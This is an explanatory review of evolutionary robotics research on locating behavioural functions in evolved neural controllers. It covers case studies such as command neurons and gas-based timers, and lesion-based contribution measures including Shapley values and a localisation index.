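# Where behaviour is produced inside evolved neural controllers

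## What is an evolved neurocontroller, and what does it mean to locate a function in one?

Researchers in evolutionary robotics breed robot controllers by artificial selection instead of designing them by hand. The controller is usually an artificial neural network, a set of simple units ("neurons") that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. An agent is a physical or simulated body with sensors and motors, acting in an environment. The network that turns its sensor readings into motor commands is its neurocontroller. Building neural networks by artificial selection is called neuroevolution, and some researchers use it to study brains. *Neuroevolution insights into biological neural computation* (Miikkulainen, 2025), a review in *Science*, covers what the method can teach about the structure, function and origins of biological circuits.

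Researchers select agents for how well they behave, without specifying what any neuron should do. A successful run therefore produces a working network but doesn't explain how it works. Whether researchers can identify particular neurons and connections as the source of an ability depends on how such networks are produced and on what "locating" an ability means.

### One generation, step by step

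Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, describes a typical experiment. An agent lives in a walled grid of 30 by 30 cells. The program scatters 250 items of poison over the whole grid and 30 items of food over a 10 by 11 zone in one corner, whose borders the agent cannot sense. Four of the agent's five sensors detect whether anything is in its own cell or the three cells just ahead, but they don't distinguish food from poison. The fifth, a kind of smell, does, but only in the agent's own cell. The agent can step forward, turn left or right, or try to eat, and eating takes a time step.

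The genome is a list of numbers, one for each connection weight. In a network of *N* neurons, five are sensory and take no input from the others. Each of the remaining *N* − 5 takes input from all *N*, so there are *N*(*N* − 5) weights. Ruppin's networks have 15 to 50 neurons, so a genome has 150 to 2,250 numbers. In the first generation these numbers are random.

Each of the 100 agents then lives alone in its own arena for 150 time steps. At every step the sensors take a reading, the network updates once, and the agent performs one motor action. The agent's fitness at the end is the food it ate minus the poison it ate. For each mating, the program draws two parents with a probability proportional to their fitness, sometimes exchanges sections of their genomes (crossover), and adds a random amount between −0.6 and +0.6 to about 2% of the weights (mutation). Fifty matings produce two children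 each, and these 100 children replace their parents. The cycle runs for 10,000 to 30,000 generations.

Many laboratories evolve neurocontrollers without mating. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, kept the best 4% of a population of 100 and filled the other places with copies of them, with random noise added. Their genome sets the network's weights, how fast the neurons react and how easily they become active. The genome for their smallest successful network, which has two neurons between the sensors and the motor neurons, has 32 numbers.

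In both procedures, selection acts on a neuron only through the neuron's effect on the score. A tidy division of labour inside the network gives an agent no advantage unless it also improves the agent's behaviour.

### The kinds of network

Ruppin's agents use **binary recurrent networks**. Each neuron is either on (1) or off (0), and switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. "Recurrent" means the connections form loops, so activity from one step can influence the next and the network can have memory.

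In a **continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN)** the neurons take graded values and change smoothly. The state *y* of neuron *i* follows the equation

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The left side is the rate at which the state changes, multiplied by the time constant τ, so a neuron with a large τ reacts slowly. The leak term −*y* makes the state decay to zero when there is no input. The sum adds the signals from all the neurons, including the neuron itself. For each signal, the function σ maps the sender's state *y* plus its bias θ to a value between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by the weight *w* of the connection from *j* to *i*. *I* is the input from outside, usually from the sensors. Evolution sets the time constants, biases and weights.

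Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, considers the continuous-time recurrent neural network arguably the simplest continuous-time model with the nonlinear dynamics and feedback of a nervous system. Networks of this type can approximate any dynamics if they are large enough, and even a single neuron can store one bit. The neuron is at rest when *y* = *w*σ(*y* + θ) + *I*. For this equation to have two stable solutions, the right side must somewhere rise more steeply than the left. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so the weight *w* of the neuron's connection to itself must be above 4. With such a weight and a suitable bias, the neuron can settle at a high or a low value and stay there after the event that put it there has passed.

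**Markov Brains** use logic gates instead of weighted sums. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes a row of values for inputs, outputs and hidden states, which were binary in earlier versions. At each update, every gate reads a few of these values, looks up the result in its table and writes it to others. The genome is a string of up to 20,000 numbers, in which certain pairs mark the start of a gene. For example, 42 followed by 213 starts a gene that encodes a gate with random outcomes. The numbers after the pair determine which values the gate reads and writes and what its table contains. Mutation alters single numbers and also deletes or duplicates long stretches, so whole gates disappear or multiply. Researchers usually treat the binary values as the neurons, but Hintze and colleagues liken the gates to neurons, so anyone who lesions a Markov Brain has to decide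 which of the two to remove.

In Ruppin's experiment the wiring was fixed and only the weights evolved. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced **NEAT**, a method that evolves the wiring too. Every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs. Some mutations add a connection, and others split an existing connection and put a new neuron in the gap. The connection into the new neuron has a weight of 1 and the one out of it keeps the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first. The program gives each new gene a serial number so that it can match corresponding genes when it crosses two networks of different shapes. It also sorts networks into species by genetic similarity and makes them compete mainly within their species, because a new part usually lowers fitness until evolution has tuned its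 weights. On the exclusive-or problem (answer "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on), which needs at least one hidden neuron, NEAT's solutions had an average of 2.35 hidden neurons.

NEAT's genome lists every connection, which becomes unmanageable in large networks. **HyperNEAT** instead evolves a small network that generates the connection weights. As Godin-Dubois explains in the overview *NeuroEvolution*, the controller's neurons have positions in space, and the small network takes the coordinates of two neurons and returns the weight between them. This makes symmetric and repeated wiring patterns easy to produce. The experimenter must place the hidden neurons by hand, but a later extension, ES-HyperNEAT, places them automatically where the evolved pattern varies most.

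### Behaviour, task and function

Behaviour is what an observer sees the agent do. Ruppin's agents, for example, travel until they find the food zone and then stay there to forage. The task is what the experimenter scores, in this case food minus poison, and the formula has no term for travelling or foraging. A function is what a part does for the whole, such as keeping the agent in the food zone once it has eaten there.

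One task can involve several behaviours. Candadai and Izquierdo scored agents on distinguishing falling circles from falling lines, and the agents had to move under the circles and away from the lines. Similar behaviour can come from separately evolved networks. Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1993), in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, examined two networks from different populations that had evolved under the same fitness function. The robots controlled by these networks behaved very much alike, and close to optimally. Watching the robots could not show whether the two networks divided functions among their parts in the same way.

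Locating a function means matching the results of two analyses, which Schierwagen (2018) describes in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*. Functional analysis breaks an ability down into simpler ones. Foraging, for example, can be broken down into detecting food, reaching it and eating it. Structural analysis breaks the system down into physical parts. The localisation hypothesis equates each simpler ability with a property of a particular part. Schierwagen objects that nothing guarantees such a match, because an ability can be broken down in more than one way, one function may be spread over many parts, and one part may serve many functions. He quotes the biologist Richard Levins on systems whose parts evolved together, where "it is no longer obvious what the proper subsystems are".

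Schierwagen concludes from this and other arguments that cognitive science should stop assuming it can understand complex cognitive systems by taking them apart. That conclusion is premature for small evolved networks. Functions may still match parts in a given network even though nothing guarantees it, and a network of ten neurons is small enough to check.

### Localisation, specialisation and modules

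Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000), in *Who Does What?*, frame the question as a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each task. Each cell holds a contribution, a number for how much that neuron adds to performance on that task. A task is localised to the degree that it depends on few neurons, which is measured down its column. A neuron is specialised to the degree that it serves few tasks, which is measured along its row. Both properties have a numerical index, which runs from 0 to 1 for localisation. Tasks can be localised without the neurons they depend on being specialised. If only one neuron contributed to every task, each task would be perfectly localised, but that neuron would not be specialised at all.

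Usage varies between fields. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses "functional specialization" to mean that a function consistently recruits only part of the system, which is closer to Ruppin's localisation. It also cautions that finding a region active during a task shows a correlation but does not prove that the region causes the performance. The definition of contribution therefore relies on lesions, in which the experimenter silences, removes or disturbs neurons and measures the change in performance.

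A structural module is a group of neurons with dense connections to each other and sparse connections to the rest of the network. A functional module is a group of neurons that together serve one function, however they are wired. Suppose a two-wheeled agent with four neurons, A, B, C and D, has two tasks: approaching a lamp in an open arena and backing away from a wall in the dark.

In the first version, A and B are strongly connected to each other, as are C and D, and a single weak connection joins the two pairs. A and B together drive the left wheel, and C and D together drive the right. Both tasks need both wheels, so silencing any one neuron makes the agent turn in circles in either task. The network has two structural modules, but neither is specific to one task.

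In the second version every neuron connects to every other with a weight of 1, so the wiring contains no modules. The lamp sensor sends a signal of 4 to A and B, which turn the left and right wheels forwards. The bumper sends a signal of 4 to C and D, which turn them backwards. A neuron switches on only when its input reaches 4. The other three neurons can supply at most 3, so their signals never decide anything. Silencing A or B ruins the approach and leaves the retreat intact; for C and D it is the other way round. If each task's contributions add up to 1, the two networks look like this:

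| Neuron | Paired wiring: approach | Paired wiring: retreat | All-to-all wiring: approach | All-to-all wiring: retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

The idle connections in the second network are plausible. Hintze and colleagues note that extra components carry no fitness penalty in a Markov Brain, so selection does not directly favour removing them. The first network shows that functional modules exist only relative to a list of functions. If the list had contained "run the left wheel" and "run the right wheel", the two pairs would have been functional modules.

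### Two extreme hypotheses

At one extreme, each function belongs to a single neuron. Neuroscientists call a version of this idea the "grandmother cell", a neuron whose activity stands for one specific concept. At the other extreme is equipotentiality, a term from the psychologist Karl Lashley, who studied how brain injury affects memory. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues, citing Lashley's 1929 book, take full equipotentiality to mean that all neurons contribute equally to a task. If each function belonged to a single neuron in a network of ten, lesioning one particular neuron would abolish a given task, and lesioning any one of the other nine would not harm it. Under full equipotentiality, every single-neuron lesion would do the same damage.

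Lashley defined equipotentiality somewhat differently. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes his definition as the apparent capacity of any intact part to carry out functions lost through the destruction of others. Lashley paired this with a law of mass action, by which performance may fall in proportion to the extent of the injury. The difference matters for lesion experiments because, if intact neurons can take over completely, a single lesion may show no loss even though the lesioned neuron contributed before. The later studies measure equipotentiality in the sense of equal contribution.

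### Why evolved agents suit the question

When an engineer builds a controller from a navigation unit and a feeding unit, the division of labour is the engineer's choice. The designer of an evolved network does not choose its internal organisation, so any division of labour in it is a finding. Ruppin makes this point when he calls such networks less biased than the usual models of neuroscience. The experimenter still constrains the organisation by choosing the sensors, the type of neuron, often the number of neurons, and how the genome encodes the network. Stanley and Miikkulainen designed NEAT's genome to list connections directly, partly because indirect encodings, which give rules for building a network, can bias the search unpredictably.

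The other advantage is that a researcher can record every neuron throughout an agent's life, silence any combination of them, restore the network exactly and run the same trial again. Animals don't allow comparable access. A network of ten neurons has 1,024 combinations of intact and silenced neurons, few enough for a computer to test them all. With fifty neurons the number exceeds a quadrillion, so the researcher has to test a sample. Ruppin, who lists these advantages, also warns that even small, fully transparent agents are very difficult to understand, and some of what an observer credits to the neurons may come from the body and its surroundings.

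## What did close study of single evolved controllers find?

The most direct way to find out how an evolved controller works is to record its neurons while the agent behaves, set aside whatever has no effect, and try to explain the remaining activity step by step. Researchers who did this traced a function to one neuron in some controllers. In others, the function came from a feedback loop between neurons or from a sequence of states of the whole network.

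### Two ways to find the middle of an arena

The two similarly behaving robots that Cliff and colleagues studied moved in a simulated circular arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. Each had two light sensors, and evolution set the direction of the sensors and the wiring of the network. At every moment a robot scored exp(−*s*|*r*|²), where |*r*| is its distance from the centre and the constant *s* makes the score negligible near the walls. Cliff and colleagues evolved eight populations of 60 for 100 generations and analysed the best network from each of the two highest-scoring populations. These networks, C1 and C2, have 15 and 16 units respectively. All connections have the same strength, and a single inhibitory signal cancels a unit's excitatory output.

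Much of C1 has nothing to do with finding the centre. Cliff and colleagues removed from the wiring diagram the units whose output went nowhere, those that mattered only when a whisker or bumper touched the wall, and those that were inactive throughout the recorded runs. Eleven units remained. Random noise inside the units still hid the relations between them, so the researchers switched it off and recorded again. Removing the noise hardly affected the robot's performance.

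The recordings pointed to unit 2, which started out as the input for a whisker but had evolved into a link between a light sensor and the motors. While the sensors face plenty of white, unit 2 is active and keeps unit 12 silent, and the robot curves towards the centre. At the centre, the dark walls fill more of the view and the light reading drops. Unit 2 then falls silent, unit 12 switches on and excites unit 14, and the robot spins on the spot. The same thing happens briefly when the robot turns to face a nearby wall, which reverses its turn and sends it back towards the centre.

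C2's sensors point 60 degrees to either side instead of 6, and it drives backwards. The unit behind its left sensor never received enough input to affect any other unit, so C2 steers by the right sensor alone. When that sensor receives enough light, unit 1 silences unit 15 and the robot turns tightly. Away from the centre, turning reduces the light reaching the sensor, so the turn soon ends and the robot continues straight. Near the centre, the light is almost even in all directions, so the robot keeps circling.

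Each controller therefore has one unit that separates approaching from staying, but C1's unit is active during the approach and C2's during the circling. Both depend on the ratio of the wall's height to the arena's width, which determines how bright the centre looks. The evidence comes from recordings, and Cliff and colleagues did not report silencing either unit to confirm its role. The explanation of C1 is clearest without noise. With noise, another unit flips at random and C1 may switch between its two kinds of turn several times during the approach, although unit 2 still separates the approach from the spin.

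### One neuron that switches an agent between two modes

Direct intervention supports a similar finding in the foraging agents from the previous section. The main source is *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 1999), a manuscript that *Neural Computation* published in 2001. Some agents had only the five local sensors, while others also had a position sensor that gave their coordinates in the arena but not the direction they faced. The agents could sense the border of the food zone in only some simulations.

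The most successful agents of both types had two modes of behaviour. When exploring, they moved in straight lines, turned at walls and ignored items to either side. When grazing, they turned to inspect such items and stayed within a small area. To find what controlled the change, the researchers clamped neurons one at a time, holding each permanently on or off, and measured how the agent moved. In successful agents, one neuron determined the mode wherever the agent was. The researchers called it a command neuron, biology's term for a single neuron that controls a whole pattern of behaviour. The table gives averages over 2,000 lives for one agent of each type.

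| Agent | Command neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Turned towards an item at its side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With position sensor | Normal | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% |
| | Held on | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% |
| | Held off | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% |
| Without position sensor | Normal | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| | Held on | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| | Held off | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |

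An agent with the neuron held on finds the food zone as fast as a normal agent but is slow to come back after leaving. With the neuron held off, it returns quickly but takes about twice as long to find the zone initially.

The two types of agent have command neurons with nearly the same role, but different information drives them. In agents with a position sensor, the neuron fires outside the food zone and is silent in and around it. Its firing also depends on the agent's direction. The silent region extends further out when the agent faces outwards, so an agent that has just stepped over the border is likely to turn back. When Aharonov-Barki and colleagues moved the food to the middle of the northern wall, the neuron's activity did not change. The agent went on grazing in the old corner, and its score fell almost to zero.

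In agents without a position sensor, the neuron's activity also matched the food zone, as if the neuron contained a map, but the pattern moved with the food. When the arena had two food zones, the agent grazed in one, left as the food ran low, and found the other. These agents scored well above the best memoryless program the researchers could write, and above a memoryless agent trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour through reward. Both comparisons suggested that the evolved agents had some kind of memory.

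The memory begins when eating strongly inhibits the command neuron and switches it off, which makes the agent graze. The neuron's threshold is about one standard deviation above the average input from the rest of the network. That input fluctuates, and eventually a high value switches the neuron back on. A strong connection from the neuron to itself then keeps it on until the next meal. The agent therefore keeps grazing while it eats often and explores when it has found nothing for a while. For one such neuron, the silent periods roughly fit a model with one fixed step followed by an exponentially distributed wait at a rate of 0.26 per step. The model's average is 1 + 1/0.26 ≈ 4.85 steps, and the measured average was 4.74.

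The network itself is deterministic, so the fluctuations come from the random scatter of items and from the smell sensor, which gives random readings in empty cells. Removing all the poison reduced the agents' performance by 10%, because the timing of their memory had evolved to rely on the poison.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also replaced the command neuron's activity with a simple random process and left the rest of an evolved network running. This process always switched off after the agent ate. At each step, it switched back on with probability *p* if the agent sensed a wall and *q* otherwise. The best version scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent, so these few rules capture most of what the neuron's timing contributes.

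In one particularly simple agent, the researchers could also describe how the neuron changes the behaviour. To a first approximation, the input to the motor neurons is

$$h = W_{\text{in}}\,s + W_{\text{out}}\,o + b + c\,w$$

where *s* is the sensor readings, *o* the motor neurons' own last outputs and *b* a steady input from the other neurons. The command neuron's state *c* is 0 or 1, and *w* lists its connections to the motor neurons. When *c* switches to 1, the fixed amounts in *w* shift every motor neuron closer to or further from its threshold, and the same sensor reading can then produce a different action. Grazing and exploration thus use the same connections from sensors to motors. The ability to tell food from poison also lies in those direct connections. It evolved early, and no manipulation of the neurons in between destroyed it.

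The researchers held this agent's interneurons (neurons that are neither sensory nor motor) at their average activity, one at a time. Fitness fell significantly only when they held the command neuron. The other interneurons still matter as a group, because they supply the fluctuating input that ends each silent period. Testing one neuron at a time cannot reveal this, which is one reason the same researchers later developed the contribution measures described in the next section.

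### Hysteresis in two motor neurons

Pasemann, Hülse and Zahedi (2003), in *Evolved Neurodynamics for Robot Control*, traced obstacle avoidance to hysteresis in a network with only two neurons apart from its inputs. A system has hysteresis when its state depends on its past as well as its present input. For example, if a thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, the heating may be on or off at 20 degrees, depending on which limit the temperature last crossed.

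The network controlled a Khepera, a miniature robot with two driven wheels. Its two inputs were the average readings of the three left front and three right front distance sensors, and each of its two neurons drove one wheel. Fitness rewarded driving forwards, fast and straight, and a collision ended the trial. Evolution could add, remove and adjust connections, but it could not add neurons. In the successful networks, each motor neuron excited itself and inhibited the other.

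Like the continuous-time neuron of the previous section, each motor neuron can settle at either of two values if its connection to itself is strong enough. Its activity *a* comes to rest where *a* = *w* tanh(*a*) + *I*, so the weight *w* must be above 1. In a simplified version of the controller that Pasemann and colleagues give, *w* is 2, and the neuron has one positive and one negative stable state for inputs *I* from about −0.53 to 0.53. An input within this range cannot switch the neuron from one state to the other. The two neurons also inhibit each other with a weight of −3.5. During a turn one is positive and the other negative, so each pushes the other further from zero. If their activities are equal and opposite, the effect is the same as a self-connection of 2 + 3.5 = 5.5, and the range widens to about ±3.5.

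The narrow hysteresis ranges set how far the robot turns at a single obstacle. The wide range gets it out of sharp corners, where the left and right sensors both detect a wall and a robot without hysteresis could turn back and forth indefinitely. Pasemann and colleagues used this explanation to build their simplified controller by hand, which is good evidence that they had found the mechanism and not just activity that accompanied it. The wide range depends on the loop, and neither neuron could produce it alone.

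They then kept the avoidance circuit fixed, added four light inputs and evolved extensions to the network until the robot sought out a lamp. One solution needed only one extra neuron, which inhibits itself, forms a loop with one motor neuron and inhibits the other. The robot stays near the lamp by rocking forwards and backwards, because the fixed circuit drives the wheels at nearly full speed and leaves it no steady way to stop. The physical robot behaved much like the simulated one. Staying at the lamp therefore depends on both the new neuron and the older circuit, which evolved for avoidance.

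### Networks with a simulated gas

At the University of Sussex, researchers evolved networks called GasNets, in which neurons affect each other through simulated gases as well as through connections. The idea comes from nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through brain tissue and alters the neurons it reaches. Smith, Husbands and colleagues (2002), in *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity*, analysed GasNets that steered a robot to a white triangle and away from a white square under very uneven lighting. The output of neuron *i* is

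$$O_i^t = \tanh\Big(K_i^t\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}O_j^{t-1} + I_i^t\Big) + b_i\Big)$$

where every weight *w* is +1 or −1, *I* is the visual input and *b* is a fixed bias. One gas raises the factor *K* in nearby neurons and the other lowers it, so the gases change how strongly a neuron responds without exciting or inhibiting it directly.

One controller had eight neurons and used two pixels of the camera image. Smith and colleagues divided its working parts into two groups. The first contains neuron 2, which drives the right wheel backwards, and neuron 5, whose output is constant. Neuron 2 strongly inhibits itself, and at its normal *K* of 4 this makes its output swing between −1 and +1. When it reaches +1, it releases one gas, which makes neuron 5 release the other. The second gas lowers neuron 2's *K* to 0.25, and the swings die away. The gas then disperses, *K* rises and the cycle restarts, producing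 one pulse every eight time steps.

The second group, neurons 3, 6 and 7, switches the robot from rotating to moving forwards. Neuron 6 receives input from one pixel, and neuron 7 from the pixel directly below it. The robot starts by rotating anticlockwise. When its view sweeps across the square, both pixels brighten at about the same time, gas from neuron 6 suppresses neuron 7, and the rotation continues. The triangle has a sloping side, so the lower pixel brightens first. If it does so at least four steps earlier, neuron 7 suppresses neuron 6 and then keeps itself active without further light. This stops the left wheel's backward drive, and the robot moves forwards. By then it has turned slightly past the triangle, but the pulses from the first group slow the right wheel and steer the robot back to the triangle.

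Both groups fail without gas. If the explanation is right, the controller should miss upside-down triangles, and flashes of light that reach only the lower pixel should fool it. The explanation gives each group a clear function, but neither group recognises triangles. Telling the shapes apart depends on the combination of the switch, the position of the pixels and the direction the robot turns.

Smith and colleagues also compared two other controllers that shared a strategy, a GasNet and a network without gas. Each measured how long the upper part of the view stayed bright, since a triangle is narrower at the top than a square. In the GasNet, the gas acts as the timer, building up while the input is bright and then decaying. In the other network, three neurons that all connect to one another drift between two stable states, taking about 10 steps to reach the "bright" state and about 30 to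 return. The researchers could explain this second timer only qualitatively, because feedback among the three neurons prevented a full quantitative analysis.

Smith and colleagues then doubled the robot's motor speed, which upset the timing, and let evolution alter only the genes for the timer. Controllers with gas regained perfect scores after an average of 10 generations, and those without gas took 409. The experiment was meant to show that gas timers are easier to tune, but it also supports the identification of the timer's parts, since changing those parts alone restored performance. The advantage was smaller in a wider sample of 20 controllers of each kind, where those with gas took 107 generations and those without took 240. *Spatial, Temporal, and Modulatory Factors Affecting GasNet Evolvability* (Husbands, Philippides and colleagues, 2010) later compared variants of the GasNet to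 find which features make it easy to evolve.

### Counting with one neuron or with many

Timing was also the subject of Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin (2006), in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*. They changed the foraging task so that an agent had to stand still on food for exactly *K* steps before it could eat. The networks had ten neurons, not counting five sensory inputs, and came in two kinds. One used binary neurons, which respond only to their present input. The other used spiking neurons, whose voltage *V* carries over from step to step:

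$$V(t) = E\,V(t-1) + u(t)$$

Here *u* is the present input and *E* is the fraction of the old voltage that remains. Evolution sets *E* for each neuron. A neuron fires when its voltage *V* passes 0.05, and *V* then returns to zero.

Saggie-Wexler and colleagues looked for the counting circuit of a spiking agent with *K* = 7 by disturbing many combinations of its 100 internal connections. They did this only while the agent stood on food, to leave its other abilities intact. The connections that mattered were those among neurons 1, 4 and 7, and one to the neuron for turning right. Food excites neuron 4, which excites neuron 7. For neuron 7, *E* is 0.43, so a constant input *u* raises the voltage towards *u*/(1 − 0.43). An input between 0.0285 and 0.05 is too weak to fire the neuron at once but fires it after a delay. Neuron 7 builds up voltage over steps 3 to 5 and fires at step 6. Its signal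 silences neuron 4 at step 7, the mouth closes on the food, and neuron 1, the forward motor, can move the agent on.

A network of binary neurons has to count differently. Its sensor readings stay the same throughout the wait, so it must pass through *K* different internal states. In an agent with *K* = 5, a different set of neurons was active at each step. No single neuron stored the count, which was a property of the whole sequence.

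Among successful agents, longer waits spread the processing over more neurons, and spiking networks used fewer neurons than binary ones. Spiking networks also evolved more easily. At *K* = 6, four of 30 runs with spiking neurons succeeded, and none with binary neurons did. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues also tried starting each run from an agent that could already count to one less. Spiking agents then reached 35, where the researchers stopped, and still counted with two neurons. Binary agents reached 15, and their number of counting neurons grew from two to six. How localised the function is therefore depends partly on what a single neuron can do, which the experimenter decides.

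In the same study, recordings of activity alone would have misidentified the neurons whose stored voltage mattered to the agent that counts to seven. The researchers checked how often each spiking neuron fired differently from a binary neuron with the same input. The difference was largest for neurons 5 and 8, but abolishing their stored voltage did little harm. The agent's counting did depend on the stored voltage of neuron 7, even though it changed that neuron's firing in only about 3% of time steps.

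### How far the cases generalise

These analyses show that certain arrangements can evolve, such as a mode switch in one neuron or a timer in a loop of three neurons. C1 and C2 alone show that similar behaviour can have different causes, so we cannot in general infer mechanism from behaviour. The analyses provide much less evidence about how common each arrangement is, because the researchers mostly studied networks that were small or unusually clear.

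Cliff and colleagues reported that almost all the networks they had analysed, including C2, had no clearly identifiable structure. The GasNet with the permanent switch was unusual, because most successful GasNets keep using vision until they reach the triangle. Pasemann's robots had two motor neurons and no hidden neurons because the experimenters had allowed nothing more. Hülse, Pasemann and colleagues also pushed evolution towards minimal networks. They wrote in *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop* (2007) that the dynamics relevant to behaviour can sometimes be derived directly from a network's structure and weights, but that this is almost impossible in most cases.

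The command neuron has the broadest support, since Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found one in successful agents with and without a position sensor, and with and without a marked food zone, though all of these agents had their food in a corner. When the researchers evolved agents with the food zone in the middle of the arena, the agents crossed the arena diagonally and still appeared to switch between modes, but no single neuron was responsible for the switch.

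## How can lesions measure what each neuron contributes?

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found the command neuron, which switches a foraging agent between exploring and grazing, by interfering with one neuron at a time. Single lesions can miss neurons that perform the same function, so Ruppin's group lesioned neurons in many combinations. They developed two methods for turning the results into one number for each neuron's contribution. The first finds the numbers that best predict the effects of new lesions. The second uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payment among partners.

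### A network of three neurons

Suppose a network scores 1 (perfect performance) if neuron C and at least one of neurons A and B are intact, and 0 (complete failure) otherwise. For example, A and B might both carry the signal from a food sensor to C, which closes the mouth. Silencing either A or B alone leaves the score at 1, because the other still carries the signal, while silencing C reduces it to 0. Single lesions therefore give A, B and C contributions of 0, 0 and 1, as if only C contributed, even though silencing A and B together also reduces the score to 0.

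The Shapley value takes such combinations into account. The experimenter starts with all three neurons silenced, restores them one at a time and notes how much performance rises at each step. The rise from restoring a neuron depends on the order, so its Shapley value is the average rise over all six orders.

| Order of restoration | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
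| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/6** | **1/6** | **2/3** |

In the first four orders, at least one of A and B is already working when C returns, so C completes the circuit. In the last two, C returns first and has no effect alone. The second neuron then completes the circuit, and the third adds nothing. C still gets the highest value, but A and B no longer look useless.

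Single-lesion scores also don't add up to a fixed total. If a task needs all three neurons, each lesion reduces performance from 1 to 0, so the losses add up to 3. If any one of the three is enough, the losses add up to 0. The Shapley values are 1/3 each in both cases. They always add up to the performance of the intact network, but they don't show whether the neurons depend on each other or replace each other. Finding that out requires a further calculation on pairs of neurons.

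Aharonov-Barki and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2000 with a network of ten neurons designed to be difficult to analyse. It contained redundant neurons, feedback from the output neuron, and a neuron that responded to its input only if two others were active. They defined performance as the activity of the output neuron. When they rated each neuron by how closely its activity followed performance, neuron 9 got a high rating although it had no real influence on the output. Lesioning one neuron at a time did not reveal the importance of neurons 4, 5 and 6, because they were redundant. Their Performance Prediction Algorithm detected all three, as well as the slight effect of the feedback.

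### Fitting contributions to lesion data

The Performance Prediction Algorithm looks for contributions that predict how well the agent will perform after any combination of lesions. A list *m* describes each combination, with a 1 for every intact neuron and a 0 for every lesioned one. Another list, *c*, holds the neurons' contributions, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. The product *m*·*c* is then the total contribution of the neurons that are still intact. A function *f* converts this total into a predicted performance. The best *c* and *f* are those that minimise the average squared error over all 2<sup>*N*</sup> combinations of *N* neurons:

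$$E = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{m}\big[f(m\cdot c) - p_m\big]^2$$

Here *p* is the network's measured performance under lesion pattern *m*, divided by its performance when intact. The function *f* must be smooth and never decrease, because Aharonov-Barki and colleagues assume that performance falls as lesions remove more of the total contribution.

In practice, the program uses a sample of lesion patterns and improves *c* and *f* in turn, starting with random contributions. For each pattern, it adds up the contributions of the intact neurons. It then finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the measured performances across all the patterns, and smooths this curve to get *f*. Next, it keeps *f* fixed and adjusts *c* as if it were training a single artificial neuron, with *m* as the input, *c* as the weights and the measured performance as the target. It rescales *c* and repeats both steps until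 the error stops shrinking.

In the three-neuron example, contributions of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for A, B and C allow a perfect fit. Every combination that works totals at least 0.75 and every combination that fails totals 0.5 or less, so the function *f* has to stay at 0 up to 0.5 and reach 1 by 0.75. Because *f* is flat above 0.75, losing A alone has no predicted effect even though A has a contribution, whereas a plain sum of contributions would predict a drop.

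However, contributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 fit just as well, with an *f* that rises between 0.8 and 0.9. So do 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, even though A and B are interchangeable. Real agents have many levels of performance, so fewer sets of contributions fit, but even when one set predicts performance well, others may too.

The predictions can be very accurate. For the ten-neuron network, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues fitted *c* and *f* to 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion patterns. The neurons in these patterns had either up to a 20% chance of being silent or more than a 90% chance. The fit settled after ten rounds. On 230 test patterns covering all degrees of damage, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.9978.

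### How localised is a task?

Once a task has a list of contributions, a single index can state how unevenly they are spread. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues define the localisation of task *k* as the standard deviation of the neurons' contributions to it, divided by the largest value that this standard deviation can have:

$$L_k = \frac{\mathrm{std}(c_{1k},\ldots,c_{Nk})}{\sqrt{(N-1)/N^2}}$$

The denominator comes from the most uneven case, in which one neuron has a contribution of 1 and the others have 0. The mean contribution and the mean of the squares are then both 1/*N*, so the variance is 1/*N* − 1/*N*², or (*N* − 1)/*N*². The index is 1 in this case and 0 when all neurons contribute equally.

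For four neurons with contributions of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.2025 for the first neuron and 0.0225 for each of the others, which gives a variance of 0.27/4 = 0.0675 and a standard deviation of about 0.26. The largest possible standard deviation is √(3/16), or about 0.433, so the localisation is 0.26/0.433 = 0.6. For the two-wheeled agents of the first section, the localisation for both tasks is 0 with the paired wiring and about 0.58 with the all-to-all wiring.

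Specialisation applies the same idea to one neuron's contributions to the different tasks, and is high when those contributions are very uneven. A low value can mean that the neuron contributes about equally to every task or that it contributes to none, because contributions that are all zero are also even.

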